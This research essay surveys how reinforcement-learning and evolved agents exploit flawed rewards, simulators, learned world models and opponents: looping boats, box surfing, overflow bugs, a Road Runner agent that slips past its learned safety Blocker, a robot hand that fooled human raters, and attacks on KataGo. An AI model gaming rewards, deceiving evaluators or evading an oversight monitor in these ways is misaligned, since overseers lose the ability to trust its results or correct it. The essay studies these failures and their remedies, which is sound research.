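Stumbling and flipping over can turn into a cartwheel, as Lambert, Zhang and colleagues explain in a blog post on the same experiments, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (2021). But before it learns to cartwheel, a stumbling cheetah scores worse than one that runs properly. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of population-based training that returns an agent to an earlier state when its performance drops. When they tuned the planning settings this way, the cheetahs reliably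 learned to run fast but never learned to cartwheel, because the software kept replacing the ones that fell over.

Agents reached this exploit only when the tuning method tolerated a temporary drop in reward, so a series of small steps that each increased the reward would not have led to it. A stricter selection method can therefore protect against some exploits by accident.

The case is limited evidence about on-policy training because the agents reused old data, planned ahead with a learned model and had a second search running on top of the first. But all of this was aimed at a higher score, and nobody had asked the agents to break the simulator.

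### An exploit within the rules

The boat-racing game CoastRunners is a useful contrast because its software worked correctly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game's score. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Despite repeatedly catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

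With the detailed reward, the StarCraft agents earned points for damaging enemy shields, and some enemies' shields grow back if left alone. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to hold off from killing these enemies, let the shields recover and shoot them down again. In both games the reward arrives in small amounts along the way, so it is easy to imagine agents learning these exploits gradually. A boat that turns back for one more target, or a soldier that waits a little before the last shot, gets slightly more points.

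These exploits are silly, but a person with a map of the course and the scoring rules could have predicted them. Nobody could have predicted box surfing from the rules of hide-and-seek. They would have needed to know how the movement code applies forces and to think of moving while standing on a box. The ramp that slips through a wall is even harder to predict, since it depends on how the engine handles contact at one angle. Much of the strangeness in simulator exploits seems to come from the simulators, because the agent is maximising reward both in the lagoon and in the corner with the ramp, but physics engines allow moves that no human player would think to try.

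### Looking for bugs on purpose

In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) trained agents at Electronic Arts to help testers find faults in game levels. The usual automated tester follows a map of walkable routes prepared in advance, so it moves predictably and never tries to leave those routes.

The researchers built a small level with one wall that looked solid but had no collision data, so a player could walk through it. The scripted tester walked around the wall every time. The learning agent at first wandered all over the level, then found that it could go through the wall and made this its normal route. It needed about 88 million frames of play to reach 80% of the maximum reward, though the team's five computers could generate 30,000 actions per second, which the team estimated was equivalent to 3,000 human players.

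This search was adversarial in that people ran it to find faults, but the agent's reward did not depend on finding them. The agent got a small reward for moving towards a goal and an equal penalty for moving away, and it learned with the same algorithm that Baker and colleagues used for hide-and-seek. An agent trained on the same level with the same reward in an ordinary experiment would have learned to walk through the same wall, because the testers' purpose affected only what they did with the result.

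The purpose did affect which flaws were there to find, because the researchers planted this one themselves on the way to the goals. An agent heading for a goal has good reason to try a wall in its way. A missing wall in a remote corner would be much less likely to show up in its final behaviour.

A second test suggests that faults might go unnoticed for this reason. The team added five spots where a player gets stuck. Getting stuck earned no reward that would reinforce it, but the agents still got stuck in all five, and the testers could locate the spots by plotting where each episode had timed out. Agents can evidently run into more faults than they exploit, and a researcher who watches only the finished policy will miss the ones they don't.

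### How often does this happen?

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers, and take them to support the view that mischief in AI agents is "the rule and not the exception". But anecdotes can't show how common this behaviour is, because people submit surprising stories and not reports of agents that behaved as intended. The 60 or so examples that Krakovna and colleagues had gathered by 2020 would be 10% of 600 projects, or 0.1% of 60,000. The two collections also overlap, since both include CoastRunners.

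The objection is right, but the true rate may not be low, because many exploits must also go unrecorded. Foerster's team could not tell from the reward curve alone that its agents had stopped fighting. A team that never watched the battles might have reported a success. Faults that developers find and repair during a project are often published very late or not at all. Foerster's account of the boundary exploit came out in 2026, seven years after the StarCraft benchmark, and 16 of the 26 anecdotes had not been documented before. A lack of published exploits for a simulator is therefore weak evidence that agents have found none.

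A few experiments do provide counts:

| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues | Versions of the game in which box surfing appeared | 3 of 7 |
| Hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues | Versions in which hiders fled behind a box | 2 of 7 |
| Flawed rewards, Pan and colleagues | Rewards for which more capable agents did worse at the real task | 5 of 9 |
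| Game testing, Bergdahl and colleagues | Planted faults that agents ran into | 6 of 6 |

None of these is a sample of ordinary projects. In the last two rows, the researchers chose or planted the flaws. The seven versions of hide-and-seek all come from one environment that the team already knew was exploitable, and they differ in how much the team varied the number of agents, the boxes and the walls from game to game.

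In hide-and-seek, the movement rule that makes surfing possible was presumably the same in all seven versions, but agents discovered the exploit in only three, all of which had walls. Without walls, training stopped at an earlier strategy, and in two versions the hiders went back to running away behind a box. When the team cut the experience in each update from 64,000 chunks to 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached the stage of locking up the ramps. When the critic received only the agent's own observations, the agents got no further than using ramps. A flaw may therefore remain in a simulator through many training runs before one is large and varied enough for agents to find it.

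A single well-documented case, such as box surfing, refutes the strong form of the assumption about adversarial search. The weak form is about a rate, which can't be calculated without the missing denominator. To measure that rate, someone would have to choose a set of simulators in advance, train agents in all of them for ordinary purposes, and inspect every resulting policy, including the boring ones.

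## What do evolved creatures and circuits add to the evidence?

Artificial evolution also produces exploits, and programmers were patching them in simulators long before deep reinforcement learning. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to badly specified tasks "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". If they are right, a very different algorithm should find similar exploits when given a flawed task. Evolutionary search is a good test because it can work without gradients or a critic and needs only one score per attempt.

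### How evolutionary search works

Evolution requires copying, random variation and selection, and a computer can do all three, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. A famous example comes from the computer artist Karl Sims. Sims (1994), in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, shows creatures made of blocks that evolved to swim, walk and jump in a simulated world. A creature's "genes" are instructions for growing its body and the small network that drives its joints. A typical run goes as follows:

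1. The computer generates about 300 creatures with random genes.
2. It puts each one in the simulated world for around ten seconds and gives it a score, such as its average speed.
3. It keeps the best fifth and deletes the rest.
4. It refills the population with offspring by copying and combining the survivors' genes, with some random changes (mutations).
5. It returns to step 2, usually for 50 to 100 generations.

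A run of this length tests at most 30,000 creatures, a tiny fraction of the number of games in the hide-and-seek run.

On-policy reinforcement learning varies the policy's actions from one step to the next, whereas evolution varies the network's weights or the creature's body, which stay the same for the whole episode. This can make some long action sequences much easier for evolution to find. Suppose a robot triggers a fault only by leaning left for 100 steps in a row. A policy that leans left or right at random would do this about once in $10^{30}$ episodes, but a single mutation could produce a network that always leans left.

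The drawback is that evolution gets less information from each episode. A creature that swims well for nine seconds and badly for one gets a single score for the whole episode, which doesn't show which movements helped.

People often say that evolution uses no gradient, but this isn't true of every version. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, point out that an evolutionary method from OpenAI is equivalent to a policy gradient. It makes many copies of a network with weights $\theta$, adds bell-curve noise of size $\sigma$ to get new weights $\theta'$, and plays a game with each copy to get a score $F(\theta')$. It then moves $\theta$ in the direction of the average of

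$$F(\theta')\,\frac{\theta' - \theta}{\sigma^2}.$$

This is the REINFORCE update for a bell-curve policy, with a whole set of weights in place of one action. (In practice the method replaces the raw scores with their ranks.)

Evolution with a varied population can also get past a temporary drop in the score. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Richard Lenski's team in which about half of the populations of self-copying programs evolved the ability to check whether two numbers are equal. In two cases, an earlier mutation had halved the program's fitness, but the program survived long enough for a later mutation to complete the function. A policy gradient method has only one policy and tends to undo changes that halve the reward.

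### Falling, twitching and overflowing

Lehman and colleagues picked 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Some describe Sims's early failures. When Sims scored creatures on average ground speed, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse before measuring its speed. A reinforcement learning agent with a fixed body could not have copied the exploit, because it depends on growing taller.

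The swimming creatures exploited a numerical error. At first Sims's simulator used the Euler method, which calculates how fast everything is moving, assumes that the speed stays constant for a short time, then calculates it again. This works badly for parts that change direction quickly. In the textbook case of a weight bouncing on a spring, the method multiplies the energy at every step by

$$1 + (\omega h)^2,$$

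where $h$ is the length of the time step and $\omega$ is how fast the weight oscillates. The true energy doesn't grow at all. Oscillating twice as fast therefore gives four times as much free energy per step.

The creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Twitching slightly faster would presumably have earned a slightly higher score, so the score probably rose gradually toward this exploit, and ordinary reinforcement learning might well have found it too.

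The aircraft exploit probably had no such slope. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping planes on an aircraft carrier. The plane's hook catches a cable, and the program controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good program stops the plane without putting too much force on it or the pilot. Feldt expected good programs to take many generations to evolve, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

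According to Lehman and colleagues, these programs created a force too large for the computer to store as a number, so the value rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

Braking harder makes the score worse until the force is large enough to overflow, so gradual improvement would have led away from the exploit. The exploit appeared so early that some of the first random programs probably braked hard enough by chance. If so, a random starting policy could also find it by chance, provided its actions could be that large.

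### The circuit that became a radio

Exploits of this kind can also occur outside simulators, even though the real world has no software bugs. *The Evolved Radio*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a search run on physical hardware to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The target frequency was 25,000 cycles per second. The circuits had ten transistors and no capacitors, the components that normally set the timing. The transistors sat on a board of programmable switches, so the computer could wire up each candidate circuit in under a millisecond and measure its output.

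Layzell first tried rewarding only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation. This failed because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so the search had nothing to select. Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was just noise, to get evolution started.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But the researchers found with an oscilloscope that some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. Bird and Layzell think these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and that the waves stayed steady enough during the 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The tracks printed on the circuit board served as an aerial. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

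The reward for noise was meant to move the circuits towards oscillation, but it also moved them towards amplifying any signal already in the room.

Even some of the genuine oscillators depended on their surroundings and stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits failed without the oscilloscope that was measuring them. A designer would normally assume that the soldering iron and the oscilloscope were irrelevant to the circuit. The same kind of mistaken assumption causes trouble in simulators, but these experiments didn't use one.

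Bird and Layzell's search was unusually free, though, because they left out the constraints engineers use to keep circuits predictable. They wanted to see what evolution would do without them.

### An unknown bug in Q\*bert

The Q\*bert case is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, because evolution changed only the weights of a network that played an Atari game from the screen. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested whether a very simple evolutionary method from the 1970s could compete with OpenAI's newer one. In each round, the computer made 798 copies of a network with 1.7 million weights, added random noise to every weight in each copy, and played one game with each. It then averaged the 50 best copies, counting the better ones more heavily, to get the next network.

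In Q\*bert, the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. One evolved network completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink and the score shot up to almost a million, but the game did not advance to the second level. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at around 24,000 and report that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

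The exploit was fragile. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the same network in 30 games, with up to 30 idle moves at the start to vary the conditions, and it scored low in 22 of them. Probably only one of the three training runs found the bug, since that run averaged 263,242 points and the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

This method uses only the ranking of the copies, so the huge score from triggering the bug has a limited effect. The best copy contributes about 8% of the average, whether it won by ten points or by a million. Many of the copies would have had to trigger the bug, or come close to it, for the behaviour to take hold. In plain REINFORCE, the size of the update grows with the reward, so a single lucky game could have a much larger effect.

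Chrabaszcz and colleagues also ran OpenAI's method, which is equivalent to a policy gradient, on the same game. Its three runs averaged at most 12,775 points, so they apparently missed the bug. This is very weak evidence that gradients can't find it, because even if each run had a one in three chance of success, all three would fail about 30% of the time.

The simpler method found a second trick, in which the player repeatedly jumps off the platform to lure an enemy to its death. Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra life, which replaces the one lost. Lehman and colleagues instead attribute the trick to a known bug that stops the game from counting the player's death. If the first explanation is right, the network was exploiting the scoring rules, much like the boat in CoastRunners. If the bug is responsible, it was exploiting faulty software.

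### Would a gradient-trained policy do the same?

Sims, Feldt, Bird and Layzell, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues all wanted working solutions, and none of their scoring rules rewarded finding a fault. Like box surfing, these cases refute the strong form of the assumption about adversarial search. They are weaker evidence about what a policy gradient would find, because evolution can redesign bodies and circuits, keep up one odd behaviour for a whole episode and recover from bad mutations.

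Dharna and colleagues compare the two methods using the example of walking without feet. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from injuries such as a broken leg. They used evolution in a simulator to prepare a large collection of gaits for the robot to try when injured. Each gait was a list of 36 numbers that set the timing and size of the joints' movements.

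The researchers sorted the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, with five possible values per foot from 0 to 100%. The search looked for the fastest gait in each of the $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations and found gaits for about 13,000 of them. In one, all six feet stayed off the ground because the robot had flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues report that the team had thought this combination was impossible.

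Dharna and colleagues call elbow-walking an exploit and compare it to the humanoid that moved on its hips. They take the similarity as a sign that reinforcement learning and evolution "routinely discover similar exploits". Lehman and colleagues class elbow-walking as a legitimate solution, which seems more accurate, because the goal of the search was a fast gait without feet, and elbow-walking is one.

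The humanoid and the elbow-walker are also not fully independent results, because Batra and colleagues trained the humanoid with an algorithm from the same family as the one that produced the elbow-walker. Both algorithms search for solutions to fill a grid of foot-contact times. For the humanoid, an evolution strategy determined how to combine the policy gradients, so the result can't show what policy gradients would find on their own.

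Faults in how simulators handle contact are a better match. Sims's jumping creatures evolved to knock the corners of two body parts together so that the collision code threw them into the air. In the video game NERO, evolved robots consistently wiggled their way up vertical walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine. The hide-and-seek seekers, which learned by ordinary on-policy training, also used a contact fault to launch themselves into the air. These cases span 25 years and three different physics engines, and the algorithms had little in common except that they kept whatever scored well. Contact faults are probably easy for an optimiser to find because a body moving around in a simulator constantly bumps into things.

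## What happens when the simulated world or the judge is itself a neural network?

The contact faults came from rules that programmers had written. Many agents now train instead in a *world model*, a network trained to predict what an environment does next. In other experiments, a network supplies the reward or decides which actions to allow. These networks learn their rules from examples, so they tend to be accurate in situations like those examples and can be badly wrong elsewhere. For these systems, "off-manifold" specifically means unlike the network's training data.

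An optimiser tends to select behaviours whose reward the network overestimates. Suppose a network estimates the reward for 1,000 behaviours that are all equally good. It has plenty of data on 900 of them, and its estimates for those are typically off by 1 point. It has little data on the other 100, and its estimates for those are typically off by 3 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest estimate among the familiar behaviours will be about 3.2 points too high, and the highest among the unfamiliar ones about 7.5 points too high. An optimiser that picks the highest estimate will therefore almost always choose an unfamiliar behaviour, even though it is no better than the others.

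Faults in hand-written code are also often all-or-nothing, like the overflow in the aircraft carrier simulator. A network's output usually changes gradually with its input, so an error that raises the reward may be small near the training data and grow farther from it. Ordinary training could then reach an exploit through small steps that each raise the reward.

### A Doom level without fireballs

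Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside a network's imitation of the shooting game Doom. In the level they chose, monsters across the room throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the level. They went about it as follows:

1. An agent played 10,000 games with random actions.
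2. One network learned to compress each frame of those games into 64 numbers.
3. A second network, the world model, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die.
4. A small controller with 1,088 weights learned to survive inside the world model, using an evolutionary method.
5. The researchers tested the controller in the real game.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move so that the monsters never fired during some games. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller's movements made it disappear. Moving this way doesn't have these effects in the real game.

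Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why a controller can exploit a learned world model. First, the model is only approximate (theirs couldn't keep track of the number of monsters in the game), so a controller can score well by reaching states unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. Second, the controller receives the model's internal memory as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state instead of just the screen.

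They addressed this by making the model more random. For each new frame, the model outputs a mixture of bell curves. One curve might represent a monster firing, and another the monster staying put. A setting called the temperature controls how often the model picks something other than the likeliest outcome. At higher temperatures, the same movements don't always have the same effect, which makes it harder for a controller to rely on a flaw.

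| Temperature | Average survival in the world model | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random actions | – | 210 |

The controller trained at 1.15 beat the top public leaderboard score of 820, though its results varied widely from game to game. At 1.30 the imitation was so difficult that the controller learned less.

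At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters never fire, whatever the player does, so the controller had nothing to dodge and the result in the first row required no exploit. The evidence for a learned exploit is the researchers' description of the vanishing fireballs. An evolutionary algorithm found that exploit, so the example doesn't show that a policy gradient would.

### Road Runner and its blocker

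*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem with a policy gradient method. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player is a bird that eats seed while running from a coyote. Researchers already knew that agents in this game learn to die on purpose, because dying at the right moment makes them repeat part of the first level, where they score more than they can on the harder second level.

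The team wanted an agent that never died on the first level. A researcher watched the agent play for 4.5 hours and replaced any action that was about to get it killed with a safe one. The team then trained an image-recognition network, the Blocker, to imitate the researcher's decisions and take over the blocking. The agent got a penalty whenever the Blocker intervened.

Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose until it was almost as high as for an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote, and the Blocker did not intervene. The researchers suspect that this position looked too different from the rest of the game for the Blocker to detect the danger. They describe the agent as "performing a random search for adversarial examples".

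The agent's reward was the game score minus the penalties. Only deaths that got past the Blocker earned the extra points, so training reinforced whatever the Blocker failed to recognise, though nobody had set up a search for such failures. In preliminary experiments, the agent had found different examples that fooled an even earlier version of the Blocker.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The agent's death rate fell from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000, compared with one in 200 for an agent without oversight. Some of the Blocker's errors may therefore have come from wrong labels rather than too few examples.

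In Pong, the Blocker had the easy task of keeping the agent's paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and it never failed. It even stopped an agent that the team had previously rewarded for going there. An agent trained only to score points did get past a network with a harder task.

### Rewards learned from human judgements

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the reward itself with a network, a method that developers of language models later adopted. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one closer to the intended behaviour. The reward model predicts a total reward for each clip, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and training adjusts it until

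$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

fits the choices that people made. Meanwhile, the agent learns to maximise the predicted reward, and people keep comparing new clips of whatever it is doing by then.

The new clips matter because the comparisons barely constrain the reward for behaviour that appears in none of them. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the agents did badly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept the same rally going forever. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behaviour had changed since the early clips, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained player hardly ever wins a point, so those clips presumably contained few examples of scoring. A program that knew the true score made the comparisons in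 this test, so human error can't be the cause.

Human error did cause another exploit in the same project. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators approved this behavior. Dharna and colleagues point out that they saw the scene from a single angle. The team added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

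These two failures need different fixes. Having people compare new clips throughout training prevents the endless rally, because it gives the reward model the examples it lacked. It would not have helped with the robot hand, because evaluators who couldn't judge depth would have kept approving the trick.

### Robots trained inside video models

Since 2025, researchers have trained robots and game-playing agents inside much larger world models. For robots, the world model usually generates a video of what would happen if the robot made a given movement, and another network judges whether the task succeeded. The policy is often a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It is first trained on demonstrations, then with reinforcement learning.

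Training a policy inside a learned world model is attractive because real practice is slow and expensive. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) allowed each method 2,500 attempts per group of tasks on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. Reinforcement learning directly on those attempts raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 44.6%. Using them to train a world model, then letting the policy practise inside it, raised success to 69.5%. On a real Franka robot arm, practice in a world model raised success from 51% to 80%, with 30 trials for each of three tasks.

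Other teams have had similar success. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presented the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. It took up to 100 million steps in the real game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presented its successor, Dreamer 4, which collected diamonds after learning only from recorded play and practising inside a world model. *World-Gymnast* (2026) reports that a robot policy trained in a video model did up to 18 times as well as one trained only by imitation, and up to twice as well as one trained in an ordinary software simulator.

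Policies do exploit learned world models, however. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes training runs in which the policy partly collapsed into movements that earned high reward in the model but were poor or nonsensical in reality. As training continued, such policies could appear to improve while they succeeded less often on the real robot.

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot had to grab a box. The policy learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose, and in the world model's prediction the box then teleported into its grasp. This may be because a hand in that pose was usually holding a box in the training videos.

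The teleporting box is as strange as any exploit agents have found in a physics engine, and it appeared while the team was trying to train a useful policy. But "first order" in the title means that the method differentiates through a learned model to compute how the reward changes with the robot's actions. The case is therefore an imperfect test of algorithms like REINFORCE, which use only the value of the reward.

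The policy in *WoVR*, which learned from scores alone, also kept improving inside the world model while its success on the actual benchmark lagged behind. These results don't show how often exploitation happens. *PlayWorld* mentions only "several" affected runs, all of them baselines for comparison with the team's own method. A good result on a real robot doesn't rule out exploitation, since a policy can learn both useful skills and exploits in the same run.

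### Penalising uncertainty

One standard remedy is to make unfamiliar situations less rewarding. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the general form as

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ measures how uncertain the model is about taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With the 1,000 equally good behaviours from earlier, take $u$ to be the typical error. If $\lambda$ is 2, the best unfamiliar behaviour still looks slightly better than the best familiar one, by 1.5 points to 1.2. If $\lambda$ is 3, the familiar one wins. But then an unfamiliar behaviour that really is 5 points better than the rest would usually lose as well.

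The same trade-off appears in a legged robot. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports training a policy in a learned model of the robot with several sizes of penalty. With no penalty, the policy earned more reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. A larger penalty narrowed the gap between the model and a conventional simulation but lowered the reward in the model.

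The penalty is only as good as the measure of uncertainty. The usual choice is an *ensemble*, a set of networks trained for the same job with different starting weights or different samples of the data. Where data is plentiful they mostly agree, and where it is thin they tend to guess differently, so their disagreement serves as $u$. This can go wrong in several ways:

- Networks trained on similar data can all make the same mistake, in which case they agree and the penalty is small.
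- Disagreement can mix ignorance with real randomness in the environment, as *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) explains. A penalty may then discourage the agent from doing something that the model understands well but whose outcome is a matter of chance.
- Ensembles can be unstable to train. According to *IPD* (2026), the networks' estimates of randomness may collapse to nothing or explode.

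Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three reward models for a different purpose, to choose clips for people to compare. They picked the clips on which the models disagreed most, and on some tasks this worked worse than picking clips at random.

In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to detect a world model's unreliable predictions. To get training examples, they had the world model predict the outcomes of recorded movements, compared each prediction with what really happened, and gave it a hallucination score $H$ between 0 and 1. During reinforcement learning, the policy gets $(1 - \alpha H)R$ instead of the ordinary reward $R$.

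On three groups of LIBERO tasks, this raised average success from 48.7% to 63.7%, but the best competing method reached 60.9%. The best penalty varied by group, with an $\alpha$ of 0.3 for two groups and 1 for the third, where hallucinations were more severe. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 27 before training, a difference too small to establish much.

The detector is also a network trained on limited data. A policy could in principle learn movements that fool both the world model and the detector, much as the Road Runner agent found ways to die that the Blocker missed.

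### Shortening the chain of predictions

A more accurate world model leaves less to exploit, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that accuracy alone rarely removes the problem. It calls a model exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. Such a pair always exists if the model's ordering of policies differs at all from the real one and the set of possible policies is large enough (leaving aside cases where all policies are equally good). This holds even among policies that are close to optimal. However, the theorem only shows that such a pair exists, and training might never reach it.

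The same work gives a condition under which the mistakes stay small. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that the designer can tolerate wrong rankings as long as the model and reality don't both favour opposite policies by more than 1 point in total. The condition then guarantees this for planning up to

$$H = 1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}$$

steps ahead, where $\delta$ is the model's largest error, over all situations, in the probabilities of what happens next. With an error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A safe horizon of 101 steps requires an error of 0.01%, so looking about ten times as far ahead takes a model that is a hundred times as accurate. This bound is pessimistic in practice because $\delta$ is the error in the worst possible situation, which the policy may never get into.

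Errors also build up because a video model predicts from its own earlier predictions. Jiang and colleagues therefore started some practice attempts just before the point where the policy tended to fail, such as a difficult grasp, instead of at the beginning of the task. When they left this out, average success on two groups of LIBERO tasks fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

### Fresh data

The third common remedy is to run the improved policy in the real environment and retrain the network on the resulting data. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) explains that a policy makes different mistakes as it improves, so the world model has to predict situations that were rare in the original data.

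Jiang and colleagues tested whether fresh data helps because it is new or only because there is more of it. On the same two groups of tasks, a world model trained on 1,500 attempts by the original policy led to 75.8% success. Adding another 1,000 attempts by the original policy raised this only to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. With the improved policy's attempts added, success inside the world model also matched success on the benchmark more closely.

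The teleporting-box study used the same approach. It started with a world model trained on 16.5 hours of robot play, then collected real-world data over several rounds. After each round, the model was retrained on the play data and everything collected since. The updated model no longer made the physical errors that the policy had exploited.

Collecting fresh data requires some of the real-world practice that a world model is supposed to avoid, and retraining may leave other errors for the policy to find. But retraining can correct the errors that the policy already exploits. Once the model correctly predicts that the box will stay on the table, the lifting pose gets no reward and training stops reinforcing it. A frozen network, such as a Go program that has finished training, isn't corrected this way and can lose repeatedly by making the same mistake.

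## What do adversarial policies against game-playing agents show?

KataGo, the strongest Go program that is free to download, plays far better than any human. Researchers have trained an adversarial policy against it, which is a program that learns to defeat one fixed opponent using only legal moves. The adversarial policy beats KataGo in 97% of games, although human beginners can beat the adversarial policy.

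Researchers trained the attacker specifically to find a weakness, unlike the agents that found simulator bugs by accident. But the attacker learned by much the same method as KataGo and got a reward only for winning, which suggests that ordinary training could find such exploits too. On the other hand, KataGo had not fixed the weakness, even though it had played far more games against itself than the attacker played in total.

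### Winning by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked agents that another team had trained to play two-player games in the physics engine MuJoCo. In You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid tries to run past another to a finish line. In Kick and Defend, one takes a penalty kick and the other defends the goal. In Sumo Humans, each tries to stay standing after the other falls, and Sumo Ants is the same game with four-legged bodies. Each agent observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

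The victims had learned by self-play against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the victims' policies and trained each attacker for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm also used in the hide-and-seek work. At the end of each game, the attacker received a positive reward for winning or a negative reward for losing or drawing. It started from random behaviour and had no access to the victim's weights or activations. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

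In You Shall Not Pass, an ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while the adversary stopped it in 86% without ever standing up. The adversary dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary in Kick and Defend never stood up either. In Sumo Humans, an adversary that falls loses immediately, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but kneeling worked less well than ordinary play against the other two victims.

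The researchers blinded the victims to test whether the attackers were confusing them or physically getting in their way. A blinded runner sees the blocker frozen in a typical starting position, whatever the blocker does.

| Blocker in You Shall Not Pass | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | about 1% |

Blinding the runner made it perform worse against an ordinary blocker, but the attacker could then almost never beat it. The attacker's success therefore depended on what the runner saw.

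Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar opponent could beat the victims, using one opponent that moved at random and another that did nothing. These opponents won 30 to 50% of the time in Kick and Defend, but less than 1% in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass.

They also measured how unusual each opponent was for the victim's network. They fitted a statistical model to the network's activations over 20,000 steps against an ordinary opponent, then calculated how probable its activations against other opponents were under that model. The attacker produced the least probable activations, but random movement produced activations that were only slightly more probable. Being off the victim's training data was evidently not enough to win at You Shall Not Pass. Reinforcement learning found some of the relatively few odd postures that harm the runner's play.

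The attack worked much less well in Sumo Ants, where 15 numbers describe the opponent's position, than in Sumo Humans, where 24 do. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this, because image classifiers also seem to be easier to fool when they have more inputs. The result is only weak evidence that the number of inputs matters, because it compares just two kinds of body, and the four-legged ants are presumably harder to topple anyway.

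### Training an attacker against KataGo

The simulated robots were not very good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from mediocre training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues chose to attack KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

KataGo's network takes a Go position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses the network to search ahead, and each step of this search is called a visit. Without search, KataGo plays like a weak professional, and beyond about 128 visits per move it is better than any human. KataGo trains by playing against itself, and the network learns to predict the winner and the moves that the search ranked highest.

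The attacker learned in a similar way, but Wang and colleagues made some changes:

- Its opponent was a frozen copy of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves.
- When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires being able to run the network on any position, but not reading its weights or computing gradients through it.
- It began with random weights and would have lost every game against the full-strength program. It therefore started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to a harder one each time it won more than half its games (later three quarters). After reaching the strongest network, it faced that network with more and more search.

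This curriculum gave the attacker a slope to climb.

### The passing trick

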